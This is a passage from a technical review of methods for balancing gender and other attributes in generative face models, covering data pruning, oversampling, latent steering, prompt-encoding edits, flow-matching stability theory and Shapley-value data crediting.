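| Pruning fraction | Probably about 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Images kept | About 8,400 | 14,000 |
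| Quota per cluster | About 350, the size of the smallest | About 583 |
| If a cluster is too small | Lower the quota for all | Take more from larger clusters |
| Images per training step | 32 | 128 |
| Training steps | 220,000 | 200,000, best result at about 140,000 |
| FID, proportional clustering | 34.46 | 25.19 |
| FID, balanced clustering | 42.63 | 22.80 |

The 2026 version left much more variety in the large clusters. From a cluster of 2,500 faces, the 2024 rule would have kept 350, or 14 percent. The 2026 rule would have kept at least 583, or 23 percent, plus a share of the shortfall from the small clusters. Balanced clustering removes the most images from large clusters, so it benefits more than proportional clustering when fewer images are removed.

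By their best checkpoint, the 2026 models had also processed more images, about 17.9 million counting repeats, compared with 7.0 million for the 2024 models. Longer training with larger batches could account for much of the general improvement in FID, but it's less clear why it would reverse the ranking of the two methods, unless the 2024 model needed more training to learn a set with fewer near-identical faces.

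Briq and colleagues blamed the poor score in 2024 on the skewed comparison set. The comparison set was skewed in 2026 as well, so the skew probably explains only part of the reversal.

A direct test would train models with both methods at a pruning fraction of 0.7, using the 2026 settings. The 2026 paper includes balanced models at that fraction in its test of different numbers of clusters, but it reports FD_CLIP instead of FID and gives no matching result for proportional clustering.

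### FFHQ and the choice of typical images

The researchers repeated the quality experiment on FFHQ, using 63,000 training images and a larger generator. With up to half the images deleted, random pruning closely matched the full dataset, as did both kinds of clustering when they kept the least typical images in each cluster. Keeping the most typical images, which had worked best on CelebA-HQ, gave worse results.

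The standard version of balanced clustering doesn't preserve quality on every face dataset. FFHQ is probably more varied than CelebA-HQ's celebrity portraits, so the images near its cluster centres may leave out more of the dataset.

On FFHQ, taking equal numbers of images from each cluster worked well when the images chosen were less typical, so the results don't rule out balancing. But the paper reports attribute scores only for CelebA-HQ. Nobody has shown whether balanced clustering would make an FFHQ model's faces more even in gender, age, skin tone or hair colour, or whether choosing less typical images would change that mix.

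## Equalising gender alone: deletion against methods that keep the data

Balanced clustering still left the output about 59 percent women because the clusters only partly follow gender. An experimenter with gender labels can balance gender directly, by deletion or other methods. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Briq and colleagues compare deletion with two alternatives on CelebA-HQ. The first, oversampling, keeps every image but shows the men about twice as often during training. The second trains one model on women and another on men, then generates half the faces with each.

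### Deletion, oversampling and separate models

The table gives their results. FD_CLIP measures image quality (lower is better). The last two columns are estimates that assume batches of 128 images, as in the main experiment.

| Training method | Women / men in output | FD_CLIP | Training iterations | Showings per photo of a man | Showings per photo of a woman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
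| Whole dataset | 67/33 | 5.29 | 140,000 | 640 | 640 |
| Oversampling men | 55/45 | 5.40 | 120,000 | 830 | 410 |
| Deletion | 55/45 | 5.62 | 80,000 | 730 | 730 |
| Two single-gender models | 50/50 | 6.25 | 50,000 each | 690 | 340 |

Deletion and oversampling gave the same gender split, so a comparison set with the original skew should worsen both scores about equally. The difference of 0.22 between them is therefore the clearest estimate of how much deletion reduced image quality, and it is small even though oversampling kept far more photographs. The paper lists the deletion model at a pruning fraction of 0.5, which implies that 7,000 images of each gender remained and that about 2,240 images of men were deleted as well as 11,760 of women. Deleting only images of women would have kept 18,480 images and might have reduced quality less.

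Deletion barely worsened plain FID, which was 24.3 against 24.24 for the whole dataset. That difference is too small to be meaningful, given the 0.38 spread that Briq and colleagues found between repeated runs. They report no repeated runs for FD_CLIP. If it varies by the same percentage, two equally good models would typically differ by about 0.11. Oversampling's small disadvantage against the whole dataset could then easily be chance, but deletion's disadvantage of 0.33 probably isn't.

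The two single-gender models did worst on FD_CLIP, partly because an exactly even mix is further from the skewed comparison set. That penalty grows roughly with the square of the change in women's share, so it should be about twice as large at 50 percent women as at 55. If it explains all of the 0.11 that oversampling lost, it would explain only about 0.22 of the 0.96 lost here. The rest may come from splitting the data, since neither model can learn from the other gender's photographs what faces have in common. An easy check would be to draw two women for every man from the same two models and score that mix against the original photographs, but the paper doesn't report one.

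Deletion reached its best result after 80,000 iterations, 43 percent fewer than the 140,000 needed when training on everything. At the speed Briq and colleagues report, that saves about four hours on four GPUs. The two single-gender models needed 100,000 iterations in total, so they were slower than deletion. But the saving is uncertain, because scores change little near the end of training and chance can decide which checkpoint is best. The paper's main text also says that training curves on CelebA-HQ levelled off at a similar pace, which is hard to reconcile with such a large difference in iterations.

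Here, oversampling, which is often suspected of encouraging a model to memorise the repeated images, repeated each man's photograph only slightly more often than deletion did. Deletion leaves a smaller set, so training on it for long enough also repeats images.

The 67/33 split in the first row matches the dataset's own, so it may not be a count of generated faces. The paper's KL score of 0.044 corresponds to about 65 percent women. From either starting point, deletion and oversampling removed roughly 70 percent of the excess of women over an even split.

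### Why the output stayed at 55 percent women

Both methods made women half of what the model saw in training, yet women were 55 percent of the output. With 4,000 generated faces, sampling error would typically move that figure by less than one percentage point. Two separate training runs ended at the same split, which makes an unlucky run a less likely explanation.

Briq and colleagues seem to have used PaliGemma to label the training photographs as well, so classifier error could produce a gap of this size only if the error differs between those photographs and generated faces. For example, generated men's faces might be smoother, causing PaliGemma to misclassify more of them as women.

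The two single-gender models could show whether PaliGemma was biased on generated faces. If it labelled their combined output as exactly 50/50, it probably wasn't. But the researchers may have entered 50/50 because they drew half the faces from each model, and the paper doesn't report how they got the figure.

The generator may also drift away from balance, as the diffusion models in *Gaussian Harmony* did after training on balanced data. The amplification that Hakemi and colleagues describe is a less likely cause, because an even dataset has no majority to amplify. But they trained all their models on skewed data, including sets of handwritten sixes and nines with splits from 60/40 to 90/10, so they did not test an even split on a real model.

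Another possible source is a component trained on other data. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) describes a diffusion model trained from scratch on 6,000 men and 6,000 women in each of three categories. The model used prompt encodings known to associate occupations with gender, and women made up 59.6 percent of the nurses it generated and men 55.4 percent of the philosophers. Briq and colleagues' face generator takes no prompt, so prompt encodings cannot be the source there. But its autoencoder was trained on the unbalanced photographs and could render men less distinctly.

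To get equal numbers of women and men in the output, an experimenter could delete a few more images of women. If the model always generates five percentage points more women than its training set contains, a set with 45 percent women would give 50 percent. CelebA-HQ has enough images of men to build such a set with 16,800 images. Nobody seems to have tested whether the five-point shift is constant.

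### Choosing different starting points for a GAN

The simplest way to balance a finished model's output is to discard surplus faces after generating them. If the output is split 67/33 by gender, this removes 34 of every 100 images, while a 55/45 split requires removing only 10. When a group is rare, most images are discarded, and the few faces that remain may not be very varied.

Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, avoid that by changing the numbers from which a GAN builds its faces. They worked with a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ and left its weights alone. First they generated 50,000 faces and scored each for an attribute such as eyeglasses. They took the top and bottom 2 percent and found the flat boundary that best separates the two sets in the space of w, StyleGAN's intermediate list of numbers. With n as the direction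 perpendicular to that boundary, they moved each w to a fixed distance α on the desired side:

w′ = w − (n · w)n + αn

The middle term removes the face's position along that direction, and the last term sets a new one. They made 2,500 edited lists for each group and dropped those whose faces the classifier still put in the wrong group. They then fitted a mixture of ten bell curves to each group's remaining lists, so they could draw any number of new faces. Drawing equal numbers from each group's mixture balances the output.

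Their score is the KL divergence to the uniform distribution plus a small penalty for changing other attributes. The shares in the table are converted from this score and are approximate.

| Attribute | Unmodified model: score | Smaller group | After shifting: score | Smaller group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.002 | 47% | 0.000001 | 50% |
| Age | 0.059 | 33% | 0.00001 | 50% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.246 | 16% | 0.0006 | 48% |
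| Black or not | 0.603 | 2% | 0.0003 | 49% |

Gender was an easy case for Tan and colleagues because the model's output was already split almost evenly by gender, according to their classifier. The results for eyeglasses and race are more impressive, but the same classifier chose the examples, filtered the edited faces and scored the output, so its mistakes don't show up in these figures. Tan and colleagues judged image quality by eye and give no FID, so any loss of quality is unmeasured.

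The editing step mattered most. For age and eyeglasses together, the full method scored 0.008, compared with 0.050 without editing, when it used only faces that the model already produced for each group. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the more varied starting points that editing provides for rare groups.

### Retraining on generated faces

A GAN can also generate the balanced training set. Jain, Memon and Togelius (2023), in *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions*, tried this for race, assuming that the original photographs were no longer available. Starting from one suitable face at a time, they made small random changes and kept the results that a classifier assigned to the same racial group. This produced 50,000 synthetic identities in each of six groups. Varying pose, expression and lighting brought the total to 13.5 million images.

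They then trained a new StyleGAN2 on these images, with an extra term in the loss that adds a penalty when any group's share of a batch falls below one sixth. They repeated the experiment on a skewed version of CIFAR-10 containing 20,431 of the original 50,000 pictures. For this dataset, they could also train a model on the full balanced set.

| | Faces: original model | Faces: retrained | CIFAR-10: skewed data | CIFAR-10: retrained | CIFAR-10: full balanced data |
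| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness discrepancy | 0.453 | 0.095 | 0.228 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| FID | 4.60 | 27.17 | 11.13 | 6.32 | 4.36 |
| Precision | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Recall | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

If one racial group was too common and the other five were equally common, the discrepancies for faces would mean that the largest group's share fell from 58 to 25 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from the balanced images. Without the extra loss term, the retrained model scored 0.099.

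Jain and colleagues argue that the very poor FID for faces is misleading because they computed it against the skewed FFHQ photographs. The FID between real FFHQ photographs of two different racial groups ranges from 12 to 60, compared with 1.76 between two separate sets of white faces. On CIFAR-10, where the comparison set was balanced, retraining improved FID. They also scored images individually, without a comparison set, and these scores changed little. One designed for faces rose from 0.550 to 0.574, while another, BRISQUE, got slightly worse.

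They are right about FID, but recall for faces fell by three quarters, which suggests a real loss of variety. The racial mix explains little of that drop, because the retrained model still generates white faces and recall measures how much of the range of real images a model covers, not the share of each group. Recall also fell on CIFAR-10, where the comparison set was balanced. Scores for single images can't detect this kind of loss. A model trained on another model's output has no access to variety that the first model missed, whereas deletion at least leaves real photographs to train on.

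### Steering a diffusion model while it draws

Parihar and colleagues' method, distribution guidance, changes each image during generation. Their diffusion model uses a U-Net, a network that squeezes an image through a narrow middle layer and expands it again. They trained small classifiers to read gender from that middle layer, which took 2,000 CelebA-HQ images and about eight minutes. At each step, the classifiers estimate the share of women and men in a whole batch of unfinished images, and the method nudges the layer's values h towards the target shares:

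h′ = h − γ · gradient of L(estimated shares, target shares)

L is the distance between the two sets of shares, and γ sets the strength. A higher γ gives a more even mix but worse images.

Steering a whole batch doesn't require any particular face to become a man. Parihar and colleagues found that faces near the classifier's boundary changed gender cleanly, while those far from it came out distorted. Assigning each image a gender in advance forces some of these difficult changes. It gave a fairness discrepancy of 0.113, compared with 0.049 for steering the batch and 0.178 for no steering. The men added by batch steering are probably the ones who looked most like women to begin with, which a count by gender wouldn't show.

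If these scores include only one of the two shares, the larger group's share fell from about 68 to 55 percent, almost exactly what deletion achieved on the same dataset. FID improved from 54.59 to 50.27 against a gender-balanced set, though part of that would come from the better mix. But steering gender and race together also improved FID against the original skewed photographs, from 49.45 to 45.37. On this evidence, the method doesn't reduce image quality, at least as measured by FID.

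The method also works less well with small batches. With only two images per batch, the discrepancy rose to 0.108 and FID to 60.12, so the method is better suited to generating a synthetic dataset than a single portrait. It is unproven for attributes with more than two values. Parihar and colleagues say that it works for three age groups and four racial groups, but every number in the table for this claim also appears in their table for pairs of attributes, apparently by mistake.

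Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FairFlow* that methods tied to the U-Net's middle layer do not carry over to the transformers in recent text-to-image systems, which have no such layer. Their method instead adds learned directions for each attribute at a few influential layers, and only during part of the generation process. Deleting training images works the same way for any architecture.

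Steering may not always need labelled attributes. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) steers towards equal shares of visual clusters that the method itself finds, and it also works without prompts. For a model without prompts, the only evidence on gender is one example, in which the number of men rose from two to four out of eight faces.

### Removing gender from the prompt's encoding

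Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, leave both the training data and the image model alone and edit the numbers that represent the prompt. They start with prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and encode them. From these they calculate a projection P that keeps as much of the variation between prompts as possible while removing directions that separate the groups:

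minimise −Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

Σ describes how the encodings vary, each row of B represents one group, and λ sets how strongly the method removes group differences. The method then applies this projection to each new prompt. Since a fully neutral encoding can produce androgynous faces, the method adds back a random amount of one group's direction.

The method was tested by generating 12 images for each of 100 occupations with Stable Diffusion 3. The fairness score runs from 0 for a single gender to 1 for an even split, and the table also shows it as the average share of the larger gender.

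| Method | Fairness | Larger gender | Match to prompt | Visual quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 0.167 | 92% | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| "Please avoid gender bias" added to prompt | 0.292 | 85% | 0.755 | 0.601 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 72% | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| Gender written into each prompt | 0.732 | 63% | 0.766 | 0.586 |

An average of 50 percent is not a realistic goal here. If each occupation was scored separately, a generator that chose gender by coin toss would average about 61 percent for the more common gender, because 12 images is a small sample.

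Writing the gender into each prompt produced a more even gender mix and better images than FairImagen. Fu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because someone has to write the prompts by hand. They also note that it produced female medieval blacksmiths, while FairImagen mostly kept them male. Chen and colleagues object that methods of this type can distort what the user asked for and miss bias that arises in the image model. The drop in visual quality is consistent with the first objection. These methods don't work for a face generator that takes no prompt.

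### When deletion is still attractive

The methods differ most in what they require and when.

| Method | What needs labels or a classifier | Extra training | Extra work when generating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | Training photographs | None, possibly less | None |
| Oversampling | Training photographs | None | None |
| Two single-gender models | Training photographs | A second model | Choosing a model |
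| Shifting a GAN's starting points | Generated faces | Boundaries and mixtures | Almost none |
| Retraining on generated faces | Generated faces | A whole new model | None |
| Distribution guidance | A small set of photographs | Small classifiers | Steering every batch |
| FairImagen | Example prompts | A projection | Editing each prompt |

Deletion is most attractive to someone who is about to train a model anyway. It requires no change to the network, the loss or the way people generate images, and no attribute labels once training starts. The balance is part of the finished model, so users who download it get a more even mix without running extra software, whereas they could leave out a separate steering step.

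Oversampling shares all of these advantages and scored slightly better on image quality. Deletion's remaining advantages are a shorter training run and a smaller dataset to store and load, and the evidence for the shorter run comes from one uncertain comparison. Saving a few hours of computing is a weak reason to discard photographs from a dataset the size of CelebA-HQ. The saving could matter more with millions of images, but nobody has run this gender comparison at that scale.

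For a model that already exists, deletion usually takes more computation than the alternatives because the model has to be trained again from the start. It also works poorly for combinations of attributes, since the rarest combination limits how many images remain. Tan and colleagues balanced race, age and gender together in an already trained GAN and cut their score from 0.726 to 0.016, though again this was measured only with the classifier that had guided the changes.

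## Why a flow-matching model can lose half its data and keep its image quality

When Briq and colleagues trained one model on all of CelebA-HQ and another on a balanced half, the two models had similar FID scores and turned the same random noise into similar faces. They call this stability and argue that it follows from what flow matching learns. Their argument explains fairly well why most generated faces change little when training images are removed, but it offers much less explanation of why the faces still look good.

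### The velocity field and its exact solution

A flow-matching model moves a point from noise to an image by following a velocity field, v(x, t). For a point x at time t, the field gives the direction and speed of its next movement. Generation starts from noise x₀ and solves this equation from t = 0 to t = 1:

dx/dt = v(x, t)

As explained earlier, the network learns this field from points x_t on straight lines between noise x₀ and training images x₁:

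loss = average of ‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

For a finite set of training images a₁ to aₙ, one field has the lowest possible loss. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, give its formula:

u(x, t) = Σ λᵢ(x, t) · (aᵢ − x) / (1 − t)

λᵢ(x, t) = exp(−‖x − t·aᵢ‖² / 2(1 − t)²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − t·aⱼ‖² / 2(1 − t)²)

The term (aᵢ − x)/(1 − t) is the velocity that would take x straight to image i in the time left. The weights λᵢ are a softmax, so they add up to 1, and an image gets more weight the closer its scaled-down copy t·aᵢ is to x. At the start, every image has the same weight, so all points move toward the average image. Near the end, each point moves toward a single training image.

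### An example with three images

Suppose each image is a single number, with image A at −4 and two similar images, B at 3 and C at 4. Halfway through generation, at t = 0.5, the velocity of a point at 1.9 depends 57 percent on C, 43 percent on B and almost not at all on A. The velocity is 3.3, and the point ends at C. If C is deleted, B gets almost all the weight, the velocity falls to 2.2, and the point ends at B, the remaining image most similar to C.

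The deletion also affects noise that never led to C, because the exact solution divides the noise equally among the training images. Deleting C leaves two images instead of three, so each remaining image's share grows from a third to half. Paths on a line cannot cross, so the shares are easy to work out.

| Starting noise | Share of noise | Destination with A, B and C | Destination without C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
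| Below −0.43 | 33% | A | A |
| −0.43 to 0 | 17% | B | A |
| 0 to 0.43 | 17% | B | B |
| Above 0.43 | 33% | C | B |

With C removed, all of its noise leads to B, and some of B's noise leads to A instead. So a quarter of the noise that led to a kept image now leads to a different one. If each image had thousands of numbers instead of one, the regions of noise that lead to different images could border each other in many more ways, and some of C's noise could lead directly to A.

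### Why one photograph dominates early

The number of dimensions also affects how soon one image dominates. For a point on the line from random noise to image i, the average advantage of i over another image j is

average of ln(λᵢ / λⱼ) = t²D² / 2(1 − t)²

where D is the distance between the two images. Briq and colleagues' compressed faces have 4,096 numbers each. If these varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, D² would be about 8,192, and by t = 0.1 image i would typically have about 10²² times the weight of image j. With two numbers per image, it would have only about 2.5 percent more. Real faces have more in common than this calculation assumes, so one face would take longer to dominate.

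Bertrand and colleagues found early dominance in real pictures too. On CIFAR-10, the velocity pointed almost entirely towards one training image before t = 0.2. They also followed the exact solution for part of the path, then switched to a trained network. Switching at t = 0.4 or later produced almost the same picture as following the exact solution to the end, so the first 40 percent of the path had already determined the result.

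### Deleting photographs from the exact solution

If one photograph dominates most of a path, deleting others should have little effect on where the path ends. Briq and colleagues tested this without training a network. They took 1,000 noise points, followed the exact solution for all of CelebA-HQ, and recorded which photograph each point reached. Then they deleted photographs at random and repeated the calculation. Among the points whose original photograph remained, fewer than 3 percent reached a different one, whatever fraction of the dataset was deleted, up to 90 percent. A synthetic dataset with 4,096 dimensions gave similar results, but points changed destination much more often in low-dimensional data.

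At a pruning fraction of 0.9, only about 100 of the 1,000 points would still have their original photograph, so the figure for that fraction comes from a small sample. The test also leaves out the other roughly 900 points, which have to end up somewhere other than their original photograph.

The researchers also measured how far deleting photographs moved the paths. With 80 percent of the photographs removed, the median distance was 0.58, compared with about 80 for paths from unrelated noise. They take this as evidence that similar photographs take over from deleted ones. But a path that switched to another photograph should move by tens of units, so these figures can hardly include the 80 percent of points whose photograph was removed. They confirm that noise that led to a kept photograph still leads to it, but don't show where the rest of the noise leads.

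No small group of photographs seems to be essential. When Briq and colleagues counted how often each photograph dominated the velocity, the top 1 percent accounted for only 2.7 percent of the total, and it took 74 percent of the photographs to reach 90 percent.

### Similar faces from different training photographs

For trained models, the researchers generated about 4,000 pairs of faces, using the same noise for both faces in a pair. They compared the two faces in each pair with ArcFace, a face-recognition network whose similarity score is 1 for identical features.

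| Models compared | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Same data, different random seeds | 0.80 |
| All images and a random half | 0.83 |
| All images and the balanced half | 0.81 |
| Two halves with no photographs in common | 0.72–0.74 |
| Unrelated faces | 0.37 |

Deleting half the images changed the faces no more than retraining did. Models trained on halves with no photographs in common, selected by opposite rules such as highest and lowest loss, still produced recognisably related faces. In an earlier workshop paper, Briq and colleagues also compared models trained on two random halves with no overlap. The similarity between their faces was 0.69, against 0.34 for unrelated pairs.

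The exact solution can't fully explain this agreement. It maps noise only to training photographs, so if the two halves share no photographs, their exact solutions would map each noise point to two different ones. Either those two photographs are already similar, or the networks learn something that both halves share.

Earlier work on diffusion models supports the second explanation. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate parts of CelebA. Models trained on up to 100 images each reproduced their training photographs, while those trained on 100,000 each generated nearly identical new faces from the same noise. Briq and colleagues' halves had only 14,000 images, which may be one reason their models' faces were similar but not nearly identical.

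Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trace much of this agreement to two simple statistics. A model that learned only the average image μ and the covariance Σ would turn noise z into

image ≈ μ + Σ^½ · z

Two random halves of a large dataset have nearly the same μ and Σ, so this formula gives nearly the same image for both. Trained networks produced images that looked similar to the formula's, but the images differed more from one network to another than the formula predicts. Faces closer to the formula's prediction were more consistent between models, but the correlation was weak (0.24).

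The same theory suggests that a smaller dataset damages fine detail first, because fine detail needs many more images than broad features such as the layout of a face. Wang and colleagues found that training on 3,000 FFHQ images at 64 × 64 pixels produced faces that were closer to the average face and had smoother textures. This effect disappeared by about 30,000 images. That could be why CelebA-HQ models keep their FID with half the data and get worse with less, although their architecture and image sizes differed from those in Wang's experiments.

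### Removing all women or all men

Random deletion leaves examples of every common kind of face. To remove one kind completely, Briq and colleagues trained one model only on faces that PaliGemma labelled as women and another only on faces it labelled as men. Average similarity, apparently to faces from the full-data model, was 0.76 for the women-only model and 0.58 for the men-only model. The difference makes sense because women are 67 percent of the dataset, so removing them changes the kind of face produced from about twice as many noise inputs as removing men does.

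The researchers looked at the faces and concluded that noise that used to produce the removed gender now produces different faces, while the rest of the noise is largely unaffected. They don't give separate similarity scores for the two groups. If noise for the kept gender had a similarity of 0.80, as after retraining, the redirected faces would average about 0.68 in the women-only model and 0.47 in the men-only model. Both are above the 0.37 for unrelated faces, so a redirected face may still resemble the one it replaced.

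Another experiment shows that the paths themselves diverge when a model trains only on men. Briq and colleagues used a small model for the first 70 percent of each path and a larger one for the rest. When the small model had trained on a balanced half of the data, the combination more than doubled the speed without reducing image quality. When it had trained only on men, FID rose to 44.92. Some faces had visible faults because the small model's path led to a man and the larger model's to a woman.

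### Changing the autoencoder or the training method

Retraining the autoencoder with a different random seed reduced similarity to 0.32, no higher than between unrelated faces. The new autoencoder encodes the same photographs as different numbers, so the same noise lies near different faces.

The cause is clearer in a simpler version of this experiment, in which the researchers reversed the sign of every number in the compressed training images, trained a new model, and reversed the signs again before rebuilding the pictures. Similarity again fell to 0.32. In the exact solution, this change sends noise x₀ to the image that −x₀ produced before. The mapping is otherwise unchanged, so getting the old face back requires reversing the sign of the noise as well. Similarity fell less, to 0.58, when the researchers changed the dataset from CelebA-HQ to FFHQ but kept the same autoencoder.

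Briq and colleagues also replaced flow matching with score-based diffusion, which learns the direction in which noisy images become more probable. They report that the two models produced completely different faces from the same noise, and conclude that the mapping from noise to image depends on the training objective. But they give no similarity score and don't state which procedure they used to generate the images.

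That conclusion is doubtful. Gao, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and Gaussian Flow Matching*, argue that diffusion and flow matching are equivalent when the starting noise follows a bell curve, as it does here. A diffusion model mixes image and noise as α·image + σ·noise, and dividing by α + σ gives a point on the straight line between image and noise that flow matching uses. The exact solutions of the two methods should therefore turn the same noise into the same image, provided that generation adds no further randomness.

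Experiments support this. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared diffusion models with different architectures, losses and ways of adding noise, all of which generated images with no randomness beyond the starting noise. Even for the least similar pair of models, about 70 percent of the CIFAR-10 images made from the same noise passed a strict similarity test. Briq and colleagues may have used a procedure that adds fresh noise at each step, or scaled the starting noise differently. Either could change the faces even if both models had learned the same thing.

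The GANs that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested did not agree in this way. Wang and colleagues point out that a GAN can rotate its whole space of starting noise and still produce the same overall set of images, so two training runs need not turn the same noise into the same image. Stability is therefore not a reason to expect a GAN to tolerate pruning.

### How balancing can still change the mix

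Deleting images changes the mix of faces even if most noise points still lead to the same output. The explanation below is an inference from the exact solution, because Briq and colleagues did not count how many noise points produced a face of a different gender after the deletion.

Changing the mix requires redirecting only some of the noise. The smallest possible share is

minimum share redirected = ½ Σ |new share − old share|

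with the sum taken over the groups. Moving from 67/33 to 50/50 requires redirecting at least 17 percent of the noise from women to men, and the other 83 percent can keep its gender.

The exact solution shows where that 17 percent could come from. The gender-balanced half of CelebA-HQ has 7,000 photographs of each gender, and each photograph gets twice as much noise as before. The following result holds if every kept photograph also keeps its old noise.

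| Original destination | Share of noise | Destination after balancing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women whose photographs remain | 25% | The same women |
| Men whose photographs remain | 25% | The same men |
| Women whose photographs were deleted | 42% | 25% to women, 17% to men |
| Men whose photographs were deleted | 8% | Men |

In this calculation, every noise point that led to a kept photograph still leads to it, yet the output becomes evenly split. The change comes entirely from noise points whose photographs were deleted, which the 3 percent figure leaves out. To reach an even split, about 40 percent of the noise from deleted photographs of women has to go to photographs of men, so the nearest similar photograph cannot always take over.

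Real models changed less, with balanced clustering reducing the share of women from about 65 to 59 percent. For that to happen, at least 6 percent of the noise samples that produced women must no longer do so. If similarity for those faces fell from 0.80 to 0.47, the average over all faces would fall by only 0.02. The gender mix can therefore change even when average similarity is 0.81.

Wang and colleagues' formula leads to the same conclusion. Balancing by gender moves the average image by 17 percent of the difference between the average woman and the average man. Most faces would change slightly, and those near the boundary could cross it. In a stronger test, Wang and colleagues split FFHQ into groups from opposite ends of one of its main directions of variation. The outputs of models trained on these groups matched much less closely than those of models trained on random splits, so stability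 should weaken as balancing changes the data more.

Briq and colleagues could check this directly by comparing the gender labels of faces made from the same noise before and after balancing. This would also show any changes from men to women, which can't be seen in the overall shares.

### Limits of the theory

The exact solution produces only training photographs, so a useful model has to differ from it. Bertrand and colleagues trained the same network on sets of 10 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The network closely matched the exact solution when the set was small, and produced new pictures only when the set was too large for it to match the solution well. An explanation based on the exact solution therefore doesn't cover how a model learns to generate new faces.

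Trained networks retain some of the exact solution's structure. Höppe, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Closed-Form Couplings for Few-Step Generation*, ran trained models backwards from training images to noise, then used the exact solution to turn that noise back into images. On all three datasets, more than 99.9 percent of the noise points returned to the image they came from. This supports Briq and colleagues' assumption that a network divides up the noise much as the exact solution does. But the test began with training images, so it doesn't show what happens to noise that leads to a new face.

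Höppe and colleagues also found that the two mappings differ greatly within each image's region of noise. One-step models trained on noise-image pairs from the exact solution had an FID four to five times as high as those trained on pairs from a trained network, so matching each photograph to its region of noise is not enough to train a good generator.

In Briq and colleagues' own results, too, stability does not guarantee quality, because a model can draw faces recognisably similar to another model's but draw them badly. The model trained on the highest-loss half had a similarity of 0.80 to the full-data model, almost the same as the balanced model's 0.81, but its FID was much worse.

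Briq and colleagues also tried to bound the error mathematically, using a result that limits the distance between the generated and true distributions:

distance ≤ exp(∫ L dt) × average velocity error

Here L measures how sharply the velocity changes between nearby points, and the average is a root mean square over the whole path. The estimated exponential factor is 24.29, so the bound is many times larger than the velocity error.

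| Training images | Error bound | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,470 | 24.24 |
| Balanced half | 1,510 | 22.80 |
| Highest-loss half | 1,510 | 33.92 |
| Lowest-loss half | 1,520 | 23.49 |
| Half of the clusters removed | 1,700 | – |

The bound is the same for the best and worst of these halves, and it is far too large to be informative, since even paths from unrelated noise were only about 80 apart on average. Removing whole clusters raises the bound by about 15 percent, which fits the idea that gaps in the data do more harm than thinning it out evenly. Briq and colleagues accept that the bounds cannot predict quality, so anyone pruning a new dataset still has to train a model and measure its image quality.

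## Choosing what to remove by its measured effect on diversity

The selection methods so far choose photographs by their labels, appearance or training error, and experimenters learn only afterwards how the choice changed the generated faces. Another approach measures that change first and uses it to decide what to delete. In *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) estimate how much each person's photographs add to the variety of faces a model generates. They mainly want to pay or credit people fairly for supplying data, but the same scores could guide pruning.

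### The Shapley value

The scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the people who produced it. Suppose contributors add their photographs to the training set one at a time. Each gets credit for the change in the model when they join, and their Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining. For n contributors,

value of i = (1/n) Σ [F(S with i) − F(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

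The sum runs over every subset S of the other contributors. F(S) is the property of interest in a model trained on S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The values add up to the difference in F between a model trained on all the data and an untrained one.

For example, suppose A and B each supply 100 photographs of young women, and C supplies 100 of older men. The property is entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the generated faces. It is 0 when all the faces belong to one group and 0.693 when the two groups are equal. If the output has the same mix as the training data and an untrained model counts as 0, the six orders give these credits.

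| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.637 |
| A, C, B | 0 | −0.057 | 0.693 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 0.637 |
| B, C, A | −0.057 | 0 | 0.693 |
| C, A, B | 0.693 | −0.057 | 0 |
| C, B, A | −0.057 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.443 |

The ranking is sensible, since C matters most. But A and B both have positive values, even though deleting either one would raise the entropy from 0.637 to 0.693. Deleting both would lower it to 0, because no women would be left. A Shapley value is an average over many possible training sets, so it doesn't measure the effect of deleting one image from the full set. Deleting several images with low values at once could remove a whole group.

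### Avoiding the retraining

An exact calculation needs a model for every possible subset of contributors. Three contributors have eight subsets, and n contributors have 2ⁿ. Lin and colleagues had 50 contributors, or about 10¹⁵ subsets, and took four hours to train and test one model.

They make two approximations. First, they test only 500 subsets and find the set of scores that best fits the results. Second, they speed up each test with sparsified fine-tuning. They take the model trained on all the photographs, delete its smallest weights to cut it from 274 million parameters to 71 million, and briefly retrain it on the full data. For each subset, they then train this smaller model for another 500 steps on that subset's photographs alone, compared with 20,000 steps for a new model. This took 23 minutes per subset, about a tenth of the time needed to train a new model.

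The weakness is that the smaller model has already learned from the photographs it is supposed to exclude, and 500 steps may not erase their influence. Lin and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded as the number of steps grows without limit, but the proof assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks don't have.

### The CelebA-HQ experiment

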